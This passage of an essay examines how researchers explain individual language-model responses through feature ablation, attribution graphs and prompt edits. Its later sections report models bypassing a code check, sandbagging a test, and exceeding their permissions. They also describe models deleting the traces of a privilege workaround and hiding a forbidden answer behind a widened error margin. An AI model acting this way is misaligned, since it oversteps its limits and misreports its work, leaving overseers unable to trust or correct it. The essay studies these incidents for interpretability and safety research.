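The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers change a group of features in the original model and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. They often set the features to the negative of their actual values. Since these features can't be negative in an ordinary run, this puts the network in a state that no prompt would produce. They also usually try the edit over different ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect, which makes success more likely. Across pairs of features, the predicted influence of one feature on the other had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first on the second. The predictions were much less accurate many layers after an edit.

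### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", it answered 95. The graph showed several routes to this answer. On one, features for the approximate size of the two numbers led to a feature for sums near 92. On another, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for adding the two, and then to features for sums ending in 5. The results combined to give 95.

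The researchers then suppressed the features for the final 6. The features for the last digit of the sum became less active too, while those for its approximate size hardly changed. The model output 98, as though it had kept the tens digit but added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but the model output 91. So the graph correctly identified which features affected the last digit, but it didn't fully predict the model's output without them.

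The labels in this example are unusually reliable. The researchers recorded each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so for these sums they know exactly when it is active. When they labeled features using only ordinary passages, they made many mistakes. For example, they thought the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was a feature for sums ending in 5, because a 5 usually came next. Ameisen and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for refusals, where the distinctions between features are much less clear.

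Lindsey and colleagues also found the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 active in text with no written sum. One passage cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume numbers count up from 1959, so the model could work out the year of publication by adding 36 to 1959, which gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This supports the label much better than any number of ablations on the original sum could, because it shows that the feature has the same role on a very different input.

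### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate reflects their own impression of how often they learned something and doesn't measure how often the graphs were right. They highlight successful cases, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

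Ameisen and colleagues describe several cases where their method failed. In one, a user scrambled the letters of a request for malware that would search for passwords, and Haiku refused. The graph contained features related to refusal, but almost everything it showed on the scrambled words was an error term. Error terms have no inputs or labels, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal. Freezing the attention patterns causes a different problem. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because of a feature for the correct option, but not how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

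The graphs also show only active features, although a response can depend on a feature being inactive. When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it couldn't find a record of him. Lindsey and colleagues traced this to "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default in conversations unless features for familiar names or known answers suppress them. Activating the known-answer features made the model name a sport, apparently at random. But activating the "unknown name" features when the same question was about Michael Jordan didn't produce a refusal. The changes also had to be much larger than the features' normal activity, so the researchers think they found only part of the mechanism.

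Other researchers have since taken up the method. Neuronpedia, an online platform for exploring features, has published replications and extensions by people from five organisations. In 2026, Hanna and Ameisen used the same kind of features to study whether models plan their rhymes. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025, revised June 2026) reports that Hanna and Ameisen require a planning feature to predict the rhyming word before the model writes it and to affect whether the model writes it.

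### Which parts concern only this prompt

An attribution graph describes one output on one prompt, but some of its parts depend on other inputs.

| Part of the graph | What concerns this prompt | What comes from other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Its value | Its direction, which the transcoder learned from many texts |
| Link between features | The value of the earlier feature and the attention patterns | The weight of the direct connection, which is the same on every prompt |
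| Error term | The activity that the features failed to reproduce | How well the transcoder's training covered prompts like this one |
| Pruning | Each feature's influence on this output | Nothing, though researchers choose the threshold |
| Label | Which aspect of the feature matters here | The passages on which the feature is active |
| Check by intervention | The change in this output | Any features that researchers copied from other prompts |

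Whether removing the feature changes this output depends only on the network and the prompt. The result would be the same if the engineer had picked the feature's direction at random. So the first row need not worry a philosopher who thinks that single comparisons can explain without laws, even though the engineer needed a great deal of other text to find the feature. The feature's label, however, is true only if the feature behaves in a certain way on other inputs.

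A feature's influence can vary more between prompts than its activity does. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features they labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to remain in all three pruned graphs. So even a correct label doesn't show that the feature mattered to a particular answer.

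To study refusals in general, the same researchers drew graphs for 200 harmful requests and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when Haiku refused. They also used the direct weights between features, which don't depend on the prompt. Many of these weights are misleading because they connect features that are never active together, so the researchers adjusted the weights according to how often the features are active together. The result is a regularity of one trained network, and it takes many prompts to establish.

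### Different dictionaries, different features

Researchers call a learned set of features a dictionary, and they can train dictionaries of different sizes on the same model. Lin and Liu describe a 2025 study in which Leask and colleagues inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. About a third of the larger dictionary's features were missing from the smaller one. Features from the larger dictionary also broke down into combinations of features from the smaller one.

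The missing third may only show that a small dictionary can't hold everything. The combinations are a bigger problem for the idea that features are the basic units of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues found something similar when they looked for a feature that makes Haiku write "during". They came up with twelve prompts that Haiku completes with this word, and no feature was active on all of them. Features seemed to be more specialised in larger dictionaries.

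This could affect the engineer's report. Suppose a larger dictionary replaces the drug-dose feature with three more specific ones. On the painkiller question their values are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, which add up to the original 2, and each has the same effect on the margin per unit as the original feature.

| Features set to zero | Margin $m$ | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Drug doses (smaller dictionary) | −1.5 | 0.18 |
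| Painkillers | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| Questions about how many | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Daily limits | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| All three specific features | −1.5 | 0.18 |

With the smaller dictionary, the engineer finds one feature that made the difference between refusing and answering. With the larger one, no single feature did, but removing any two of the three would have been enough. So would removing the youth feature, which adds 0.5 to the margin here, together with either of the first two. Halpern's definition of actual causation therefore gives five minimal causes of two features each, up from one with the smaller dictionary, even though the network and its response are the same. Two dictionaries of equal size could also disagree like this if their training started from different random points and divided up the activity differently.

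Lin and Liu argue that if no dictionary is uniquely correct, attributing behaviour to individual features is unjustified. That would be a good objection to calling the drug-dose feature a basic part of the model, but it doesn't refute the claim that removing this direction lowered the margin by 3. That claim is true whichever dictionary the direction came from.

High label scores don't show which dictionary is right either. Birardi and Paulo report that Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that labels can score about as well for a network with random weights as for a trained one. A random network still receives real text, so one of its features might be active whenever the word "tablet" appears, and the label "the word tablet" would then predict that feature's activity very well. A good score therefore doesn't show that the network learned the concept in training, or that later layers use it.

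### Changing the output through the wrong direction

An intervention can seem to confirm a label even when the model doesn't normally use the labeled direction. According to Lin and Liu, Makelov and colleagues showed this in 2024 for experiments that copy part of the activity from one run into another, and called it an interpretability illusion.

Consider an invented network with two separate directions. The activity along one of them, $u$, is 2 on questions about doses and 0 on all others, but later layers ignore it. The activity along the other, $w$, is 0 on every prompt people enter, but it would affect the output if it changed. On the painkiller question, the refusal margin is

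$$m=1.5+3w.$$

Suppose the engineer studies a third direction, halfway between these two. Activity along it is higher on dose questions than on cooking questions, so "drug doses" seems a good label. The engineer then copies the activity along this direction from a cooking question into the painkiller question.

| Run | $u$ | $w$ | Margin $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller question | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
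| Halfway direction copied from a cooking question | 1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Only $u$ copied from a cooking question | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The edit removes the activity along the halfway direction, which subtracts 1 from both $u$ and $w$. The model becomes more likely to answer than to refuse, as one would expect from the label. But the change came from $w$, which is the same on every real prompt. All the information about doses is in $u$, which has no effect. This is a case of the hidden pathways that Grant and colleagues warn about, and here the direction's activity also makes a false label look right.

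A defender of these experiments can reply that splitting a direction this way proves little, because even a good direction can often be divided into a part that later layers ignore and a part that they use. In another network, $u$ and $w$ might both be 1 on dose questions and 0 on cooking questions. The same edit would then set both to 0, as real cooking questions do, and $w$ would carry information about doses. This reply seems right, but it means the engineer has to check how $w$ varies on other prompts before trusting the label.

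### Testing a label with further prompts

Birardi and Paulo automate this kind of check with a method they call probe prompting. They start from an attribution graph for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Another language model picks out the concepts in the prompt and writes four or five new prompts, called probes, that mention them in similar sentences. The method then records which word each feature is most active on in each probe.

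In the original prompt, one feature was most active on "is", so it might have been a detector for that word. In the probes, it was also active on other small words, and most strongly on a "the" just before "capital". Birardi and Paulo concluded that the feature makes the model output "capital". Fixed rules sort the features into four types: those that respond to one word, those that respond to a group of related words, those that respond more diffusely to a relationship, and those that promote a particular word in the output. Features with the same type and name form a group. On the Dallas prompt, 458 of the graph's 1,182 features went into eight groups. A published graph for this prompt, labelled by hand, had 21 features in five groups.

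Birardi and Paulo tested whether the labels were right by suppressing the feature groups for one state and amplifying those for another, to make the model give the second state's capital. This worked for 72.8% of the 2,450 ordered pairs of states, compared with 0.7% for equally large sets of randomly chosen features from the same layers. With Austin as the target, their groups succeeded for 40 of the 49 other states and the hand-labelled groups for 38.

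These figures are for the best edit they found for each pair, after trying seven combinations of the city, state and capital groups and searching for a strength that worked. The random sets got the same search, so the difference between the labelled groups and the random sets is still good evidence that the labels captured something. But an edit found this way doesn't show that the model normally uses those features at anything near that strength.

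The results also varied by subject. The edits worked for 77.8% of pairs when the question was who wrote the book a character appears in, 41.7% for the founder of the company behind a product, and 18.9% for the first name of a painter. In the abstract of the conference version, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo write that the labelled groups behaved as predicted in every subject, which overstates the results for painters. They tested one model, in English, on facts that take two steps to recall, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on a refusal. They also adjusted their rules by hand and didn't measure how much the results depend on the thresholds.

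In three of their four subjects, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did, but only the labelled features reliably led the model to the intended new answer. So if the engineer makes a refusal disappear by ablating a feature, that is weak evidence for the feature's label, since many unrelated edits might do the same. A better test of the youth feature would be to amplify it while the model answers an adult's question about holidays. If the label is right, the model should start writing as if to a child.

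The choice of probes matters too. Birardi and Paulo use probes that all mention the concepts in question, but suggest that near misses, which differ from the original in one confusing respect, would be more informative. For the youth feature, the engineer could ask about the cold remedy in four ways.

| Who is asking | Expected activity if the feature registers young users | Expected activity if it registers school |
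|---|---|---|
| A pupil going on a school trip | High | High |
| A teacher going on a school trip | Low | High |
| A child going to a birthday party | High | Low |
| An adult going to a party | Low | Low |

The messages from the teacher and from the child at the party can separate the two labels, which the user's original message can't do if it reads like the pupil's. Testing four prompts falls far short of establishing a general law about the feature, but it would rule out a mistake that no ablation on the original prompt could reveal.

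### When several descriptions can all be correct

More than one dictionary can be right even when they disagree. A company can break down a rise in its costs by department or by country, and "marketing" and "France" may both be correct answers to where the rise came from, because the same spending appears in both breakdowns. Davidson similarly argued that causes are the same events however people describe them. The smaller invented dictionary describes the activity behind the refusal as one feature, and the larger one describes it as three. They agree about every edit that both can express, since setting all three specific features to zero changes the network in the same way as setting the drug-dose feature to zero.

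Joshi and colleagues also reject the demand for a single true description, because the available experiments may fit several. For example, if a text's topic and mood always changed together in the data, researchers could find a feature for the combination but not one for each. Further experiments might separate topic from mood, or reveal a feature that has no ordinary name.

This defence works for descriptions that make compatible predictions. If one engineer reports that the model refused because of the drug-dose feature and another names the three specific features, they don't contradict each other, although the first report is easier to use. The defence doesn't justify a label that is wrong about other prompts. "Young users" and "school" fit the second user's message equally well, but they predict different activity when a teacher asks the same question. If the feature responds to school,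 the explanation that the model refused because it took the user for a child is false, even though the ablation changed the response as reported. To rule this out, the engineer has to know how the feature behaves on other prompts in this model, but not whether any other model has such a feature.

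## How explanations of particular responses have fared in tests

The invented networks show how an explanation of one response could go wrong. Researchers have also tested explanations of real models' behavior, but hardly any of these tests match the engineer's, which involves ablating a feature to explain one response a user received. Most concern how often a model behaves in some way, and several involve reading a model's internal activity without changing it.

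### Features behind two kinds of bad response

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried their attribution method on two models with known faults. The first had learned in training to give inaccurate health information, and had then started behaving badly on other topics. The second sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They compared good and bad responses to the same prompts, using 35 pairs for the first model and 148 for the second. For each model, they selected the 100 features whose attribution scores differed most between the bad and the good responses.

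They tested these features by steering, which means pushing the model's activity along or against a feature's direction while the model writes. Many of the features either improved a faulty model's behavior when suppressed or worsened a separate, well-behaved model's behavior when activated. More of them had one of these effects than in a comparison set of 100 features, chosen because their activity differed most between the two models. This is good evidence that attribution finds causes more reliably than differences in activity alone.

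Activating one feature raised misaligned behaviour by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, in both cases more than any other feature Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested. They called it the "provocative" feature, a name that fits its effect on the output better than it fits the texts that activate it. GPT-5 summarised the passages on which the feature was most active as long political argument, but described the responses written under steering as provocative and aggressive.

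The scores are averages over many pairs, so these results explain a tendency, and the feature with the highest average may not contribute to every response. Suppose one feature adds 2 to the score difference in 20 of the 35 pairs and nothing in the rest, while another adds 1 in every pair. The first would rank higher, with an average of 1.14, but would explain nothing about 15 of the bad responses.

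The figures of 53% and 40% are even weaker evidence about any single response, because they come from activating the feature in a model that didn't have the fault. They show that the feature can produce the behaviour, but not that it produced any particular response of the faulty models. Suppressing the feature in a faulty model is closer to what the engineer did. To explain one of the 35 bad responses, an investigator would still have to compute the scores for that response alone and check them by ablation.

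### Predicting what a prompt edit will do

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for causes in the prompt instead. In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". Given the values 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. The model made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it did so in one of 30, so the original names were apparently a cause of the mistake.

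Their system, CHIVE, finds and investigates such cases automatically. It samples 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real chatbot conversations. A language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. An agent then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, sampling 30 new responses for each, and a separate judge scores how well the results support the agent's explanation. Each investigation costs about $2 in fees for the Claude models.

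Each investigation therefore explains a tendency on one prompt, which is much narrower than a type of behaviour but broader than a single response. The distinction between a tendency and a single response hardly matters when an edit has a very large effect. If 26/30 and 1/30 were the exact rates, the calculation used for the sampled refusal would show that at least 96% of the mistaken responses would have been free of the mistake under the new names. For an edit that lowers a rate from 90% to 40%, that minimum would be only 56%.

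Karvonen and colleagues then used these experiments to test whether interpretability tools help anyone understand a response. A predictor, also a language model, read one transcript and a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. The researchers kept only clear cases, in which the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. Even the false claims were plausible, because the investigating agent had chosen to test them.

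Some predictors could also make up to five calls to one of three tools. The first was an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The second was a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of the activity at a given token. The third was a sparse autoencoder, which listed the 15 most active features at each chosen token with their labels. The table gives the scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that a predictor rated a randomly chosen true claim as more probable than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

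| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the transcript, and two of them made Gemini perform considerably worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B. It also held when the researchers allowed more calls or had another model improve the instructions overnight.

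The predictors did use the tools. With Opus as the predictor, the written descriptions raised accuracy on false claims from 74% to 81% but lowered it on true ones from 73% to 63%. The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which nobody had mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. The predictor that saw only the transcript got this right.

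The three tools read the model's activity without ablating or steering anything. Karvonen and colleagues excluded ablation and steering because the correct answers came from experiments on the model, and a predictor that could intervene might more or less repeat those experiments. Their result is therefore no evidence against the engineer's ablation, but it does count against concluding that a feature labelled "drug doses" caused the refusal just because it was active.

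The researchers also describe several limits. Anyone who can sample the model can run the edit, so the test is a proxy for harder questions that can't be checked this way. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes. Nobody knows the highest achievable score, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit. Information about what causes what may be in the model's weights rather than its activity, in which case attribution graphs, which the researchers didn't test, might do better.

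Similar tools had helped in earlier tests on models with implanted faults. For *AuditBench*, for example, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. Karvonen and colleagues think such training makes concepts appear in a model's activity that are absent from the prompt and therefore easy to notice. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, and it is hard to tell which part.

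Karvonen and colleagues tested one possible defence of the tools, that their purpose is to suggest causes nobody has thought of. The test used four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data had paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. Two older Claude models, given only a description of each behaviour, included the published cause in their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that choosing between hypotheses is often harder than thinking of them.

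The engineer could also ask the model why it refused. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether models have special knowledge of their own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how prompt edits would change its responses, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the result was the same with the roles reversed. In a narrower task, other researchers have found that models predict their own behaviour better than other models can. But the models in Karvonen's test seem to have relied on general patterns that an outsider could learn equally well, so a model's account of its own refusal may also be a generalisation.

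### Was it deliberate?

When a model does something harmful, its developers often want to know whether it was a mistake. *Model Incrimination* (2026) investigates this in six multi-step tasks in which models do something concerning. The researchers first look for possible explanations in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and then test them by changing the task or its surroundings. Since nobody can look up the true reason, they judge the explanations by whether independent experiments agree.

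The same researchers describe one investigation in a later essay, *If we had a misalignment warning shot*. They asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese reasoning model, to add an automatic check to a code library and then save its changes. The library already contained many errors that the check looks for, so the check blocked the save. In 13% of runs, the model violated its instructions by bypassing the check instead of fixing the errors. Its reasoning included remarks that fixing them would be a lot of work.

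| Possible explanation | What it predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model was avoiding effort | It will evade the check less often when there are fewer errors | It did |
| The model thought it should leave the errors alone | Asked about the situation as an outsider, it will sometimes advise leaving them | It never did |
| The model knew the user would object and wanted to hide what it had done | It will choose a narrower review of its work more often after evading the check | It did not |

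They concluded that the model was lazy, and that they had no substantial evidence that it knowingly defied the user. They are much less sure of the second conclusion, because the model may have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice of review, or been willing to defy the user but not to cover it up.

These experiments changed the task and left the model's internal features alone. They also had to explain a tendency, because the essay defines a motive as a simple factor that helps explain behaviour in many different situations. Nobody could discover such a factor from a single run.

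Other cases in the essay have similarly innocent explanations. DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a mathematics test after reading a document about the consequences of scoring too well, apparently because it often took the document as an instruction to underperform. Kimi wrote the answers to practice problems directly into its solution, but stopped when it had to state after each step whether it was at risk of doing this. The researchers took this as a sign of poor judgement rather than deliberate cheating. But I would expect a model that knew it was cheating to stop too if it had to report on itself at every step, so the experiment doesn't distinguish the two explanations very well.

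The essay reviews ten cases of concerning behaviour with innocent explanations. The researchers picked these cases to show that such explanations are possible, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often concerning behaviour is innocent. The essay also credits the interpretability researcher Jack Lindsey with the more basic objection that one part of a model might drive an action while another represents disapproval of it. There may then be no clear answer to whether "the model" meant to do it.

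### Incidents in a system card

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), the report on abilities and safety tests published with the model, explains several incidents partly from the model's internal activity. It uses sparse autoencoder features and an activation verbalizer, which, like the natural-language autoencoder, produces written descriptions of the activity at particular tokens.

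| What the investigators wanted to explain | Internal evidence | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| The model searched for login credentials | They steered a feature up and down | New continuations of one transcript |
| It removed the traces of a permissions workaround | They read features and descriptions | One transcript |
| It hid that it had seen the answer to its task | They read features and descriptions | One transcript |
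| Whether awareness of being tested improves its behaviour | They suppressed directions linked to such awareness | Many test conversations |
| Whether it took a particular conversation for a test | They read descriptions and a separate measure of the activity | Individual conversations |

The credentials case comes closest to the engineer's experiment. The model had looked for credentials in a part of the operating system that exposes details of running programs. The investigators sampled new continuations of this transcript while steering a feature for unsafe and risky code. Suppressing the feature made the model attempt the task by ordinary means. Moderately activating it also made the search less common, because the model more often refused to go on. In some other cases, moderate activation made the bad action more common, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths. Anthropic thinks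 weak activation prompts the risky idea and strong activation triggers disapproval of it. Someone who had only activated the feature on this transcript would have concluded that it discouraged the search, so it was important to steer in both directions.

In the permissions case, the model couldn't edit some files it needed to change. It added code to a configuration file, where the code would run with unauthorized privileges, and made the code delete itself afterwards. The model wrote in a code comment that the deletion was to keep later file comparisons clean. As the model ran the deletion, features for strategic manipulation were active, and the verbalizer described a "cleanup to avoid detection".

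In the third case, the instructions put some database records off limits, and those records held the answer the model had to find. One of its searches was too broad and revealed the answer. The model submitted it without disclosing this, and widened the stated margin of error so that the result wouldn't look suspicious. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which Anthropic took as a sign that this step was an accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared.

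A reader could have learned much of this from the transcripts, where the model called its permissions workaround "sneaky" and wrote that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The internal readings add the most when the text looks innocent, as with the comment about file comparisons, but those readings also have the least other evidence to confirm them. The conclusion about the accidental search is even weaker, because a dictionary can lack the relevant feature.

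In their summary for Anthropic's blog, Karvonen and colleagues discuss claims of this kind in system cards. Some claims only report what the model seems to have represented, which can be useful, but they often also imply something about what would otherwise have happened. A statement that a model regarded its workaround as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have used the workaround otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims from such readings as suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the model's internal activity. They also want system cards to separate what the tools revealed from what a reader could see in the transcript. They acknowledge that elaborate behaviour, such as deceiving a grader, may have clearer internal signs than the simple mistakes in their own test.

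In the permissions case, researchers could suppress the manipulation features while the model plans its code and see whether it still makes the code delete itself. This would show whether the features mattered, but not whether they stand for an intention to deceive. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) similarly notes that a person can act on an assumption without believing it, as when a builder treats every wire as live. The difference shows in how the person behaves when the evidence or the stakes change. The paper argues that readings of a model's activity are too coarse to make such distinctions without tests of its behaviour in many settings.

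The work on test awareness shows that evidence for a tendency can be better than evidence for any single case. Awareness of being tested seems to affect some behaviour, since suppressing the relevant directions in an earlier version of the model made it modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist misuse, though the effects on deception and power-seeking were limited. In one conversation, the model responded to hints of suicidal thoughts by gently mentioning crisis lines, and the verbalizer described the exchange as a safety test. But Anthropic reports only readings for this conversation, so we can't tell whether the model would have responded differently if it had thought the user was real.

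Anthropic also found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour. A pattern found for one feature may therefore not hold in a later version of the same model, let alone in another model. Some changes in behaviour were easier to explain by searching the training data for key phrases than by studying features.

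### Editing the prompt instead of the network

Given these results, one could argue that the engineer should have edited the prompt instead of the network. After a prompt edit, the network computes every internal value in the usual way, so the values can't form a combination that no prompt would produce. The investigator needs no feature dictionary or labels. Users can also understand the explanation, such as that the model refused because the question was about a dose. One of the main lessons of *Model Incrimination* is that simple methods like reading the chain of thought and changing the environment are highly effective.

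Neither that work nor CHIVE compared prompt edits with ablation. CHIVE compared predictions made with and without internal readings, and used prompt edits to decide which predictions were right. Prompt edits also have some of the same problems as ablation. For example, an investigator who removes a word usually has to put something in its place. Gemma wrote a story about secret charitable giving for a headline which claimed that a television star "gave the crew more than expected". Changing "crew" to "fans" removed the charity from the story, but another replacement might have kept it. When Karvonen and colleagues had a second agent carry out edits from a written description, about one claim in ten failed to hold up. Redundant causes can also hide an effect. If two phrases in the prompt are each enough to cause a refusal, the model will still refuse if only one is removed.

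A prompt edit also changes many features at once. Suppose the engineer rewrites the painkiller question to ask how many tablets come in a packet. In the original invented model, this lowers the drug-dose feature from 2 to 0.4. Suppose it also makes the user seem older, lowering the youth feature from 1 to 0. The engineer can restore each feature in turn to see which change mattered.

| Run | $F_1$ | $F_2$ | Margin $m$ | Probability of refusal |
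|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Rewritten question | 0.4 | 0 | −1.4 | 0.20 |
| Rewritten, drug-dose feature restored | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Rewritten, youth feature restored | 0.4 | 1 | −0.9 | 0.29 |

The prompt edit shows only that the wording mattered, while the internal edits show that it mattered mainly through the drug-dose feature. An engineer deciding whether to suppress the feature needs the second result, but one who only wants to advise the user on how to ask may not.

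Some suspected causes don't correspond to any part of the prompt that an investigator can cleanly change. If a model behaved well because it treated a conversation as a test, without mentioning this in its output, making the conversation more realistic would also change much else. Karvonen and colleagues accept that internal tools are most needed in such cases. Intervening on the model's internal activity has a clear advantage here, provided the investigator has found the direction that represents the suspected cause.

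Both methods are harder to use when the response consists of actions. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Nobody could responsibly repeat such an attack on a real system to see whether a different prompt or an ablated feature would have prevented it. Investigators could simulate the system, but the result would then depend partly on the simulation.

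### Should an explanation of one response predict others?

CHIVE relies on counterfactual simulatability, a standard that judges an explanation by how well it helps someone predict what the model will do after a related change. The standard is attractive because anyone with access to the model can check a prediction, while the true cause is usually unknown. But the engineer set out to explain Monday's refusal, and a singularist could reasonably object that the explanation covers only that refusal.

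The objection is weaker than it looks when the change is to the cited cause. If someone attributes Gemma's mistake to the parameter names, but the mistake is just as common after the names change, the explanation either fails by Woodward's standard or needs to mention a backup. Most of CHIVE's claims are roughly of this kind, since they concern one change to the original prompt.

A correct explanation of one response may not predict the responses to different users or questions. In the invented network where the two features interact, the explanation of the refusal on the painkiller question is correct even though it leads to a wrong prediction for a much younger user.

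Even predictions about the original prompt can fail when the explanation is correct. In the network with a backup, the drug-dose feature caused the refusal, yet the model still refuses without it. A fair test would have to keep the backup inactive, and editing a prompt usually can't do that.

Predictive success is also an imperfect guide. Opus scored 0.814 from the transcript alone, without an explanation. It may have used general knowledge of what tends to influence language models, which can produce good predictions without identifying what happened in a particular case. For the same reason, an explanation that is true but obvious from the transcript would not raise the score.

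The score also depends on who receives the explanation, even though the cause of the behaviour is the same for every recipient. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, then gave the explanations to other models to use in making predictions. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made specific, confident claims about edits, and those claims were often wrong.

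Tests based on repeated sampling also leave out rare responses. CHIVE ignores behaviour that occurs less than 30% of the time, because 30 samples can't measure small rates precisely. But developers may need to explain a response that a model gives once in a thousand runs. An engineer can directly compute the probability of the token at which such a response diverges from the usual one, with and without a feature, however small that probability is.

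The test is fairest for explanations that are already general. Explaining Kimi's evasion by laziness implies that the model will evade the check less often when there is less work to avoid, and it would count against the explanation if the model didn't. The engineer's claim that a certain direction made the difference on Monday implies no such prediction. But if the engineer adds that the direction represents drug doses, it is fair to ask what the direction does when another user asks about a dose.
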